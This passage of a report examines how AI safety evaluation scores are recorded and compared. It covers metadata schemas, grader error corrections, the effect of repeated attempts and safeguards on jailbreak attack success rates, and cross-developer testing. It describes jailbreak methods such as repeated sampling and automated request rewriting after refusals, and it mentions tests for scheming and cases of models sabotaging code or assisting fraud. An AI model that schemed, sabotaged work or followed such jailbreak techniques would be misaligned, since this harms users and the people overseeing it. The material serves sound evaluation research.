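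The schema has five blocks. The right-hand column gives the share of results with an entry in a field, averaged over the 31 formats.

| Block | What it records | Share filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, and whether that was the developer or an independent party | Not given |
| Model | Which model, and through which service or software testers ran it | Name 100%; service 27%; size 3% |
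| Generation settings | Settings that affect the model's responses | Temperature 23%; maximum length 23% |
| Results | Test data, metric, score and uncertainty | Address of test data 96%; metric code 77%; sample size 30% |
| Individual items (optional) | Each question, response and score | Not given |

Temperature controls how random a model's responses are. The maximum length (max tokens) can cut off a response before the model reaches an answer.

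These averages give every format equal weight, so a format with ten results counts as much as one with 100,000. If every result counts equally, the service is missing or unknown for 98 percent of them, compared with the 27 percent average across formats. The figures differ so much because one contributor, alphaXiv, supplied 71 percent of the test runs. The 27 percent describes how formats differ rather than what a user who picks a result at random will usually find.

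Several features of the schema resemble statistical practice. Contributors mark in each record whether a lower score is better, which would prevent a program from ranking attack success rates as if they were refusal rates. They leave unknown settings blank rather than entering likely values. The maintainers leave accepted records unchanged and publish corrections separately. When sources report different results, the database keeps both. For example, it has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 percent for the model LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test, which came from different testing software.

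### What 50,000 results leave out

In June 2026 the same community of researchers used this database for a much larger audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). They combined the database's records with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and built a public tool that shows which details are missing. The corpus had 101,955 results from 30 organizations. The main findings use four different denominators, which are easy to mix up.

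| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Only one party reports a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores differ by more than the threshold on some metric | 7.2% | Pairs with more than one reporter, roughly 900 |
| Scores differ by more than the threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores from different organizations for the same model, benchmark and metric |

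For the first finding, Reuel and colleagues looked only for the temperature and the maximum length in most tests. For agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in many steps with tools, they also required the testing software, the plan and the limits on the run. No agentic result included the plan or the limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and independent testers had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings, while independent testers gave 16.6 percent on average. Even when the temperature and maximum length are both reported, two attack success rates may not be comparable, because neither setting shows how many attempts were made at each goal.

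Reuel and colleagues also scored how fully each benchmark was documented, using 28 fields, and the median score was 10.7 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from the tool's limited coverage rather than from benchmark designers failing to document their work. The tool had automatically generated descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93 percent and the others 11 percent. The overall median is low because two-thirds of all benchmarks have no description. Some of the missing information may well be in the original papers.

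### How often do organizations disagree?

Scores diverged in 94 of the 181 groups with comparable scores, or 51.9 percent. This doesn't mean that half of all AI test results are unreliable, because 98.2 percent of pairs had nothing to compare, and people may be more likely to repeat tests on popular models or benchmarks. The 7.2 percent figure, in contrast, may understate divergence because it counts pairs as not diverging even when nobody could check them. There are about five times as many pairs with several reporters as groups with comparable scores, so most of those pairs presumably had no two scores on the same metric.

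How researchers group the scores also matters. For MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Reuel and colleagues report six models with divergent scores from different organizations, but a screenshot of their tool shows 82 out of 172, presumably because the two counts are based on different groupings.

The threshold is 5 percent of the metric's range, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100, and it does not account for sampling error. Suppose a model can answer half of all questions of a certain kind, and two organizations each test it on their own random sample of 200. Their scores will differ by more than five points about 30 percent of the time by chance alone. With 20,000 questions each, a gap that large would almost never occur. Groups with many organizations are also more likely to cross the threshold, because the tool compares the highest score with the lowest.

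The threshold can also be too high for safety metrics, since the rates are often close to zero. If one organization had reported Claude Fable 5.1's harmful response rate on the API and another had reported its rate on claude.ai, the tool would not have flagged the difference, because the rates are slightly less than five points apart, even though one is more than ten times the other. A better rule would be to compare the difference with its margin of error and, for small rates, to check the ratio as well.

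Some disagreements are far too large for sampling error to explain. On MMLU-Pro, the model QwQ-32B scored 76.4 percent in one organization's results and 12.0 percent in another's. Other disagreements may come from mistakenly treating different models as the same one. Reuel and colleagues cite scores of 20.9 and 61.8 percent for "Llama 3.2", but that name covers models of several sizes, and the two organizations may have tested different ones.

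Names are hard to match because each source spells them differently. In samples of 200, the software identified 98.3 percent of models correctly but only 77.4 percent of benchmarks. It creates a false disagreement when it merges two different benchmarks, and when it splits one benchmark in two, it hides the fact that two organizations reported on the same benchmark. The shares of 98.2 and 51.9 percent could therefore both be somewhat too high. A concordance table of benchmark names that people maintain and check would help.

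The corpus is also unrepresentative because it has too many English-language benchmarks and large, advanced models, and includes only results that someone contributed or that software could collect.

The developer was the only reporter for 0.8 percent of safety results, compared with 15.1 percent of agentic results and 12.5 percent of general ones. Independent testers evidently run public safety benchmarks often. But the tests in system cards are mostly private, and outsiders can't run a private test without the developer's help, so the 0.8 percent is probably poor evidence about the refusal and jailbreak rates that developers publish. The safety category is also rough, because a language model assigned the labels from the benchmarks' names alone and people then corrected some of them. Some agentic tests, such as hacking exercises, carry both labels.

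### A record for one attack success rate

The record below is invented. It combines fields from STREAM and Every Eval Ever with others that the comparison of system cards showed were needed. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in statistical metadata, such as an SDMX code or a SIMS report heading.

| Field | Entry | Statistical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 4.2 percent (21 of 500 goals); lower is better | Value and unit |
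| Population | Requests in English for help making chemical weapons; 500 drawn at random from a large private pool | Population and sample |
| Counting rule | A goal counts if any attempt produces a response that the grader judges usable | Definition |
| Test dates | November 10–12, 2026 | Reference period |
| Who ran the test | The developer | Source |
| Sampling error | 1.8 points either way | Sampling error |
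| Break in series | New grader since October; the old one gives 5.0 percent on the same responses | Break flag, with a bridge study |
| Status | Checked and normal | Observation status |
| Restricted details | Requests withheld; an independent institute has confirmed the description | Confidentiality status, in part |
| Grader | A named language model; agreed with experts on 92 of 100 responses | Coding of survey answers, in part |
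| Model version | Version of November 3, through the API | None |
| Generation settings | Temperature 1.0; at most 4,000 tokens per response | None |
| Attempts allowed | 10 per goal | None |
| Attack method | A program that rewrites the request after each refusal; the developer did not train the model against it | None |
| Safeguards active | System prompt on, classifiers off | None |

Most of the first nine rows could go into a statistical database with little change. The last five are new because they describe the system being tested and how much effort the testers made. In a jailbreak test, moving from one attempt to ten changes the quantity being measured, so the number of attempts belongs in the definition of the figure. In SDMX terms, it should be a dimension rather than an attribute. Careful statistical offices also record how many times interviewers tried to reach a household, but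 those extra attempts improve the estimate of a quantity that stays the same.

Every Eval Ever could hold this record today, though some parts fit better than others. It has places for an automated grader, the grader's instructions and a metric's parameters. The Evaluation Cards software already treats "pass@k", the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k tries, as one metric with k stored as a number. Developers could record an any-of-k attack success rate the same way.

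The schema fits safeguards less well because its main fields include none for them, so a contributor would have to describe them under additional details. One developer might write "classifiers off" and another "no output filtering", and a program could not determine whether these meant the same thing. A short code list would solve most of this, with separate codes for the system prompt, filters on requests, filters on responses, monitoring across conversations and "not recorded".

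### Will anyone fill in the forms?

Reuel and colleagues give good reason to doubt that better forms will help much. They point out that developers have not widely adopted manual forms and checklists, which repeat work that already goes into system cards. Staff often finish those cards under pressure to release a model. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many of STREAM's criteria take only a few sentences to meet, and that their three-page template might save time. That is plausible for details like the number of questions or the type of grader, but less so for a human baseline, which a company may have to recruit experts to measure.

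Automatic extraction avoids most of the extra work. Every Eval Ever has converters for three common testing programs, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. When testers run a benchmark in Inspect, the log can contain the model, the settings, the tools, the limits and each response. The converter copies these into the schema, which produces a nearly complete record with almost no added work.

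However, software can't extract information that nobody recorded. The database in which 96.5 percent of results lack a basic setting relies heavily on automatic collection. Many developers' figures appear only in a document, and by then the software can't access the log. It would therefore be easiest for developers to export the record when they run a test, even a private one, and to remove sensitive requests and responses before publishing it.

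The other part of the reply is that visible gaps put pressure on developers. The EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* offers them a checklist for raising their signals, a way to correct wrong numbers, and a verified mark for results submitted through their organization's account. The tool lists missing fields but gives no grades. Reuel and colleagues worry that with grades, companies might present a well-documented test as a good one, and they admit that some still could without them.

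So far there is little evidence that this pressure works. One of the tool's own fields, which states whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, depends entirely on voluntary disclosure, and its fill rate in the June audit was zero. That may be an unfair test because the tool was new, and the project still lists tracking changes over time as future work. Visible gaps are most likely to help where a developer left something out through haste or habit. A company has a reason to leave the number of attempts blank if it knows that disclosing it would make its attack success rate look worse than a competitor's.

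## Experiments on how test procedure and grading change a score

When a developer's report omits the grader or the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the missing detail could change the score by one percentage point or by fifty. Researchers can measure the effect by keeping the model fixed and changing one part of the test, as American statisticians tried to do with their new unemployment questionnaire. Some of these experiments used models from 2023 or 2024, whose exact scores matter little now, but several experiments from 2026 used recent models.

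### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, who proposed the two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs), define what an ASR is meant to measure using a threat model with three parts. The success criteria determine which responses count as harmful. The goal distribution determines which harmful goals matter and how often each one comes up. The third part, called the conditions, covers everything else, including the attacker's resources and information.

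Testers can't apply the success criteria or the goal distribution directly. They use a grader in place of the criteria and a limited set of requests in place of the distribution, and both substitutes can be poor. Suppose a developer prohibits election advertising and grades responses with a program that searches for campaign slogans. If the program flags a history essay that quotes a slogan, the attack success rate (ASR) goes up even though the model broke no rule.

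Testers must also decide how to combine several attacks into one rate. Suppose they try ten prompt templates on 100 goals, and each template works on a different ten goals. The ASR is 100 percent if a goal counts as met when any template succeeds, but 10 percent if they report the rate for the best single template. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies use the name "Top-1" for both calculations.

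The mix of test requests (the goal distribution) affects comparisons between kinds of harm within one report. A model may have a higher attack success rate (ASR) for adult content than for crime only because the testers wrote more innocent requests about adult content. If both sets were random samples of what users ask, the difference would show where harmful responses are more common in practice.

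### Fifty attempts instead of one

If each attempt at a request independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The any-of-k ASR for a whole test is the average of this quantity over all requests, so it depends on how p varies between requests, which one-shot ASR doesn't measure. Suppose two models both have a one-shot ASR of 20 percent. Model A always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the others, while model B complies with each request one time in five.

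| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% |
| 50 | 20% | 99.999% |

The top row is closer to what an attacker faces if a service suspends accounts after a couple of flagged requests, and the bottom row is closer if the attacker can open new accounts freely.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for an older one. The new method had 392 responses to choose from per request, while the older one had a single response. With a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, an attack succeeds at least once in 392 attempts 98 percent of the time.

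To see the effect of the number of attempts, they reran the study's 100 requests 49 times under each of its 49 combinations of settings. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 ASR rose steadily with temperature. Raising the temperature made the model less likely to comply with many requests but gave it a small chance of complying with others that it had almost never complied with before, so it became less like A in the table and more like B.

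In another experiment, they sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak method, and got an attack success rate of 83 percent. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31 percent for one plain attempt at each, and 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts allowed. Most of the methods had scored below 60 percent on this model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but many of the methods may have added little to what an attacker could achieve by repeating the request.

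### "Harmful" requests that break no rule

The same 160 requests were all meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that a model could answer many of them without breaking any policy. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult website subscriptions work. In some categories, models complied with 80 to 94 percent of the requests on a single plain attempt.

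They checked the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests asked whether the model *could* do something prohibited, such as generate campaign materials, without giving the details needed to do it. The original study had reported an ASR above 80 percent in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's explicit prohibition.

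If two of the ten requests in a jailbreak test are acceptable, a model that correctly answers both has an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 20 percent. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) propose in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that jailbreak tests include only content that most or all developers consider harmful.

### How grading errors change the rate

Most testers use a program to grade responses, because people can't read so many. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it correctly marks as successful attacks. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as successful. The observed ASR combines the correct marks with the false alarms:

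observed ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally safe, since half of each system's responses are harmful. The grader is 80 percent accurate on both. The counts below apply their figures to 100 responses from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses marked as successes | 38 of 50 (TPR 0.76) | 45 of 50 (TPR 0.90) |
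| Safe responses marked as successes | 8 of 50 (FPR 0.16) | 15 of 50 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct grades | 80 | 80 |
| Observed ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe only because the grader wrongly flags more of its harmless responses and misses fewer of its harmful ones. If a developer reported "80 percent grader accuracy" for both systems, readers would have no warning of this. Changing the grader can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based grader gave ASRs of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the figures were 64 and 36 percent.

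False positives matter most when the true rate is low, as it is for many current models. If 1 percent of responses are harmful and the grader has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the observed ASR is 0.009 + 0.0495, or about 5.9 percent. More than four-fifths of that is false alarms. Repeated attempts increase the error, because each safe response is another chance for a false alarm. With an FPR of only 1 percent and independent errors, a perfectly safe model would have an any-of-50 ASR of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent.

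*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on responses to jailbreak attempts against four open models. People reviewed 6,642 responses that an automated grader had flagged as harmful and judged only 1,437, or 22 percent, to be harmful. The study then tested four other graders on a balanced sample of these responses, and on average they did only slightly better than a coin flip. One grader was right about 45 percent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and up to 58 percent of the time on those of a larger Gemma model, so its error rate varied between models, as in the example above. Combining several graders didn't fix this, because sometimes they all agreed on the wrong answer.

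The coin-flip result applies to hard cases. The sample contained no responses that the first grader considered safe, whereas most responses in an ordinary test are plain refusals, which are easier to recognize. But an ASR counts only flagged responses, so wrongly flagged ones raise it directly. For one small model, the researchers multiplied each attack method's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. After this adjustment, the method that had the highest ASR, which relied on generating a great many responses, had the lowest.

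### Correcting for the grader

Anyone who knows the grader's two error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50 for system B, so the false difference disappears. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and adds a confidence interval.

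To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses that the program has also graded. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the grader has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 and marks 30 percent of responses as positive, so the corrected rate is zero. Even with unlimited test responses, about 200 human labels were needed to get the interval under ten points. Distinguishing developers whose rates differ by tenths of a point would require a much better grader, far more labels, or both. When harmful responses are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the FPR, so people should mostly label safe responses. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

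With too few labels, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether AI recommendation systems suggest items that exist in a catalog. For one catalog, the grader's specificity (1 − FPR) was estimated from three labeled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Reusing a grader's error rates from one model on another can also make a comparison worse. If testers measured the grader on system A and applied the result to system B, they would calculate B's rate as (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.73. The gap between two equally safe systems would grow from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions and found that a correction with shared error rates favored the wrong model with high apparent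 confidence.

This happened because graders could judge one model's answers much better than the other's. TPR − FPR measures this ability, and is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. One grader scored 0.18 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. On math questions, the same grader scored 0.64 and 0.67, and estimates were more reliable. Because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, a low value also magnifies any calibration error. At 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the FPR can move the corrected rate by almost ten points. Developers therefore need separate labels for each model they compare, at least until they have shown that the grader has similar error rates on those models.

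### With and without safeguards

Safeguards can move a refusal rate across almost the entire scale. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none or all of the same kind of request, depending on the variant. Tests with safeguards on show what ordinary users get, while tests without them show what an attacker would have after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the safety research organization FAR.AI, argues that developers should report test results both with and without safeguards, and illustrates the point with four models from 2024. The researchers couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they instead asked chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

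| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would group o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knew far more and could do more damage if someone bypassed its safeguards. With only the middle column, they would group it with GPT-4o, which was much more willing to help. The chemistry scores are an imperfect stand-in for a test without safeguards, because a model that knows an answer may still be unable to guide someone through a dangerous procedure.

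A system prompt can raise or lower the rate of harmful responses. On claude.ai, Anthropic's system prompt cut the rate to about a tenth of what it was without one. When Beyer and colleagues ran an automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 77 percent with the system message recommended by the model's developer and 47 percent with no system message. Readers therefore need to know what a system prompt was for, as well as whether one was used.

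Smaller details also affected the ASR. With a system message present, it ranged from 71 to 85 percent, depending on how Beyer and colleagues formatted the conversation, filtered the attack text and rounded the model's internal numbers. A careful researcher might make any of these choices. Sampling error may account for part of the range, because many public jailbreak tests have only 100 to 500 requests. With 150 requests and a rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

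### How much computing the model may use

The computing budget is an important part of elicitation in dangerous-capability tests. Testers often set it in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. About 8 percent of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

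A low token limit particularly affects long tasks. In AISI's data, the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so models run out of tokens first on the tasks that would most worry a safety team. AISI estimates that one simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The token budget can therefore change a developer's conclusion about risk. AISI calculates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best recent models on cybersecurity tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget. In an earlier AISI experiment on seven models, raising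 the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau.

More computing doesn't always raise a score, though. On the health test HealthBench, every model in AISI's experiment stopped improving within its usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which describes a joint testing exercise, found that one model regularly reached its token limit on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but gained almost nothing from a much higher limit. In *CTFExplorer* (2026), a hacking study, GPT-5.2 solved between 55.0 and 62.5 percent of the targets across all the budgets and numbers of AI agents the researchers tried.

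AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) partly supports this. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some lower-scoring runs. Models often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the crucial evidence.

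So no single conversion factor can turn a low-budget score into a high-budget one. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low token limit can make two developers' models look more alike than they are. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports scores from single attempts under a fixed budget. It argues that such scores can't be plotted on the same axis as the best of several attempts that use extended reasoning.

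### The same test on different software

Even when two organizations use the same questions, their software can produce different scores. LLaMA 65B, for example, scored 63.7 percent with one organization's software and 48.8 percent with another's. That case is old, and a 14.9-point gap is unusually large for a multiple-choice test.

To find the causes of such gaps, Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests from HELM, a public testing framework, on three models and compared their results with HELM's published ones item by item. One test could not be compared because the order of the data had changed, so the same recipe selected different examples. On another, HELM's records for the Pythia model contained empty responses, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real responses with low but nonzero scores. On a third, about 92 percent of the item scores matched, and random variation in the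 responses probably explains the mismatches.

Average scores would have hidden these causes. If 8 percent of items are scored differently, the averages can differ by up to 8 points, or not at all if gains and losses cancel out. Anyone who saw only Pythia's score of zero could have concluded that the model was incapable, when the fault was probably in how HELM ran it.

Software affects scores more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organization Epoch AI, reports that changing the agent's software shifted scores on a coding test by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on a customer-service test differed by 23 points between its own API and a standard one. Some companies that host other developers' models cut responses short or return errors, and a careless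 tester may count these as wrong answers.

Batzner and colleagues also found that the best agent program depends on the model. Replacing one program with another raised accuracy for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for the next version. Testers can compare models by using the same simple program for all of them, but this may underestimate what each model can do with a program designed for it. To measure each model's best performance, they have to give up some of that uniformity.

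The computing resources available during a test also affect the score. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Anthropic ran the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels. The scores at the highest and lowest levels differed by 6 points. Modest increases in resources mainly prevented crashes, while larger ones let the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. The organizers of Terminal-Bench have since recalibrated the time, memory and processing power for each task in version 4.0. Many of the remaining errors come from models that refuse the task or exceed their output limit.

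Scores vary somewhat even when the model, test procedure and grading stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of three models on a coding test. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they chose.

On simple tests, by contrast, differences in software may hardly matter. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 multiple-choice questions. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, a spread that chance could produce with so few questions. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its GPQA scores and the scores developers reported for top models. Independent organizations can therefore reproduce one another's figures without identical software, at least when questions are fixed and answers are easy to check.

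### Which differences are largest, and which can be repaired?

The table lists the largest differences from these experiments and those on safeguards and graders in earlier sections. The last column shows whether someone with the instance-level data could recalculate the score without rerunning the model.

| What changed | Largest difference found | Repair from instance-level data |
|---|---|---|
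| Safeguards | Refusal of almost none or all of the requests | No, except where the developer saved responses that a filter blocked |
| Grader | ASR of 96.0 or 2.7 percent | Yes, by grading the saved responses again |
| Number of attempts | ASR of 31 percent for 1, 83 percent for 50 | Only to a smaller number |
| System message | ASR of 77 or 47 percent | No |
| API | 23 points | No |
| Testing or agent software | About 15 points | Only if the difference lies in the scoring |
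| Hardware | 6 points | Partly, by identifying runs that crashed |
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 2.2 to 6.0 points | Averaging several saved runs reduces it |
| Computing budget | Time horizon of 2 or 14 hours | Only to a smaller budget |

The order is rough because nobody has varied all these things on one model, and the table shows the most extreme result for each, which may be far from typical. For example, the 96.0 percent came from a crude keyword search that few developers would use today. The computing budget is last only because AISI's clearest result is in hours rather than points. Still, the effects in the first three rows are so much larger than those for software and hardware that a reader comparing two ASRs should check safeguards, graders and attempts first.

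Simple arithmetic can correct for a difference in the number of attempts. Suppose a developer made 100 independent attempts at a request and two succeeded. The chance that ten attempts picked at random from the 100 all failed is (90 × 89) ÷ (100 × 99), or about 81 percent, so the any-of-10 success rate for that request is about 19 percent. If the attacking program learns from each failure, the order matters, and the analyst should use the first ten attempts instead. If the developer stopped at the first success, the analyst can still check its records to see whether that success came within ten attempts.

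*Beyond Success Rate* applies the same idea to computing budgets. It rescores completed runs, counting a success only if the model reached it within a lower limit. This works best if the model wasn't told its budget, since being told about a limit may change how it works. Analysts can also remove requests that break no policy, or give more weight to some kinds of harm so that the mix of harms is the same for two developers.

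Regrading requires human labels for both models, because a grader that is new to both developers' responses can still make different errors on each. If the responses are too dangerous to share, each developer would have to run the common grader on its own records.

All of this depends on what the developer saved. Chouldechova and colleagues had hoped to reanalyze existing records of jailbreak tests, but the records lacked the necessary detail, so they reran the models. They could do this because anyone can download Llama 2. Outsiders can't do the same with a private test, or with a model version that its developer has withdrawn.

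## Tests run by one body on several developers' models

Outsiders can't rerun a developer's private test, but they can write their own and run it on several developers' models. This is input harmonization: one tester chooses the requests, the number of attempts, the software and the grader, so these no longer differ by accident. The main benefit is that errors affecting every model equally cancel out when models are compared. If a grader adds three points to every model's attack success rate, each rate is wrong but the difference between any two is right. But graders can err more on one model than on another, which makes the difference wrong too. Readers may trust that difference more because both models were given the same test.

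### Two rivals exchange their tests

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API and compared them with four of its own models. Newer models have replaced all six, so the exercise is now useful mainly for its lessons about method.

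VentureBeat reported that the two companies broadly agreed that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were resistant to jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. Because each company wrote its own tests, this agreement is stronger evidence than either company's ranking alone.

OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it had different access to the two companies' models and knew its own much better. Some of its tests also targeted its own models' weaknesses. In one, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that human testers had found would get particular OpenAI models to break their standing instructions. Both Claude models did better than OpenAI's o3, as one would expect from a test built that way.

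OpenAI had developed most of its 13 tests for scheming, such as lying about a failed task, using its own smaller reasoning models. It ran each test 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. A few extreme results could dominate the averages. For example, a model that schemes every time in one test and never in the other 12 averages 7.7 percent, the same as a model that schemes 7.7 percent of the time in every test. OpenAI therefore also counted the tests in which each model's rate was zero, below 5 percent and below 50 percent.

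Differences between the products caused another problem. In one test, the model had to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer. OpenAI's API accepts a "developer message" as well as a system message, and with one o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI compared the models using system messages alone, which made the conditions equal but left out a protection that OpenAI's customers could use.

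Grading errors also affected the two companies' models unequally. For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 prohibited questions, disguised each in about 20 ways, and scored each model on the most harmful tenth of the results. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of this gap came from grading errors, which affected every model but were more common for Claude.

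In one example, a landlord asked how to conceal discrimination against tenants with babies or disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused outright, and the grader marked this as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful screening criteria and told the landlord to apply them equally, which the grader marked as a failure. A shared grader can therefore favor one developer's style of refusing. Scoring only the worst tenth of responses probably added to the problem, since a harmless response that the grader mistakes for a very harmful one falls into that tenth.

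Anthropic said it expected such exchanges to be "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. In Anthropic's later comparisons, a single team tested several developers' models. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that generates test scenarios for a behavior the tester describes, and reported results for four behaviors on 16 models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), co-written by a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), described cases in which models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Case studies like these can show that a failure happens, but they don't establish how often, so they are a poor basis for ranking developers.

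### Wrong answers as a share of what?

The 2025 exercise also included factual questions, which the models had to answer without searching the web. The Claude models declined as many as 70 percent of them. On SimpleQA, a test made up of short questions, OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, and they gave more correct answers and more wrong ones than the Claude models did. The ratio of correct to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Anyone ranking the models has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

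Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that also publishes a safety index, makes that choice in its "hallucination rate". The rate divides the number of questions a model gets wrong by the number it doesn't answer correctly, so the denominator leaves out correct answers. The example below uses invented figures for 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 28 |
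| Declined | 8 | 42 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 28% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 13% | 48% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 40% |

On the last measure, model A looks worse, although it gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. The measure is valid for the narrower purpose of estimating how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. But each model's denominator is the set of questions it missed, so even the guessing rates describe behavior on different questions, and model A's 20 are probably harder, on average, than model B's 70. The unemployment rate has a similar weakness, because people who give up looking for work leave its denominator as well as its numerator. Publishing all three counts would let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

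### Grades relative to a reference model

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes grades instead of rates. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests every system with prompts in 12 hazard categories and uses a set of grading models to judge whether each response violates a common standard. MLCommons then compares the system's share of violating responses with that of a reference built from smaller, openly available models. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the reference violates the standard in 2 percent of responses.

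| Grade | Rule | Range if the reference is at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1 percent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

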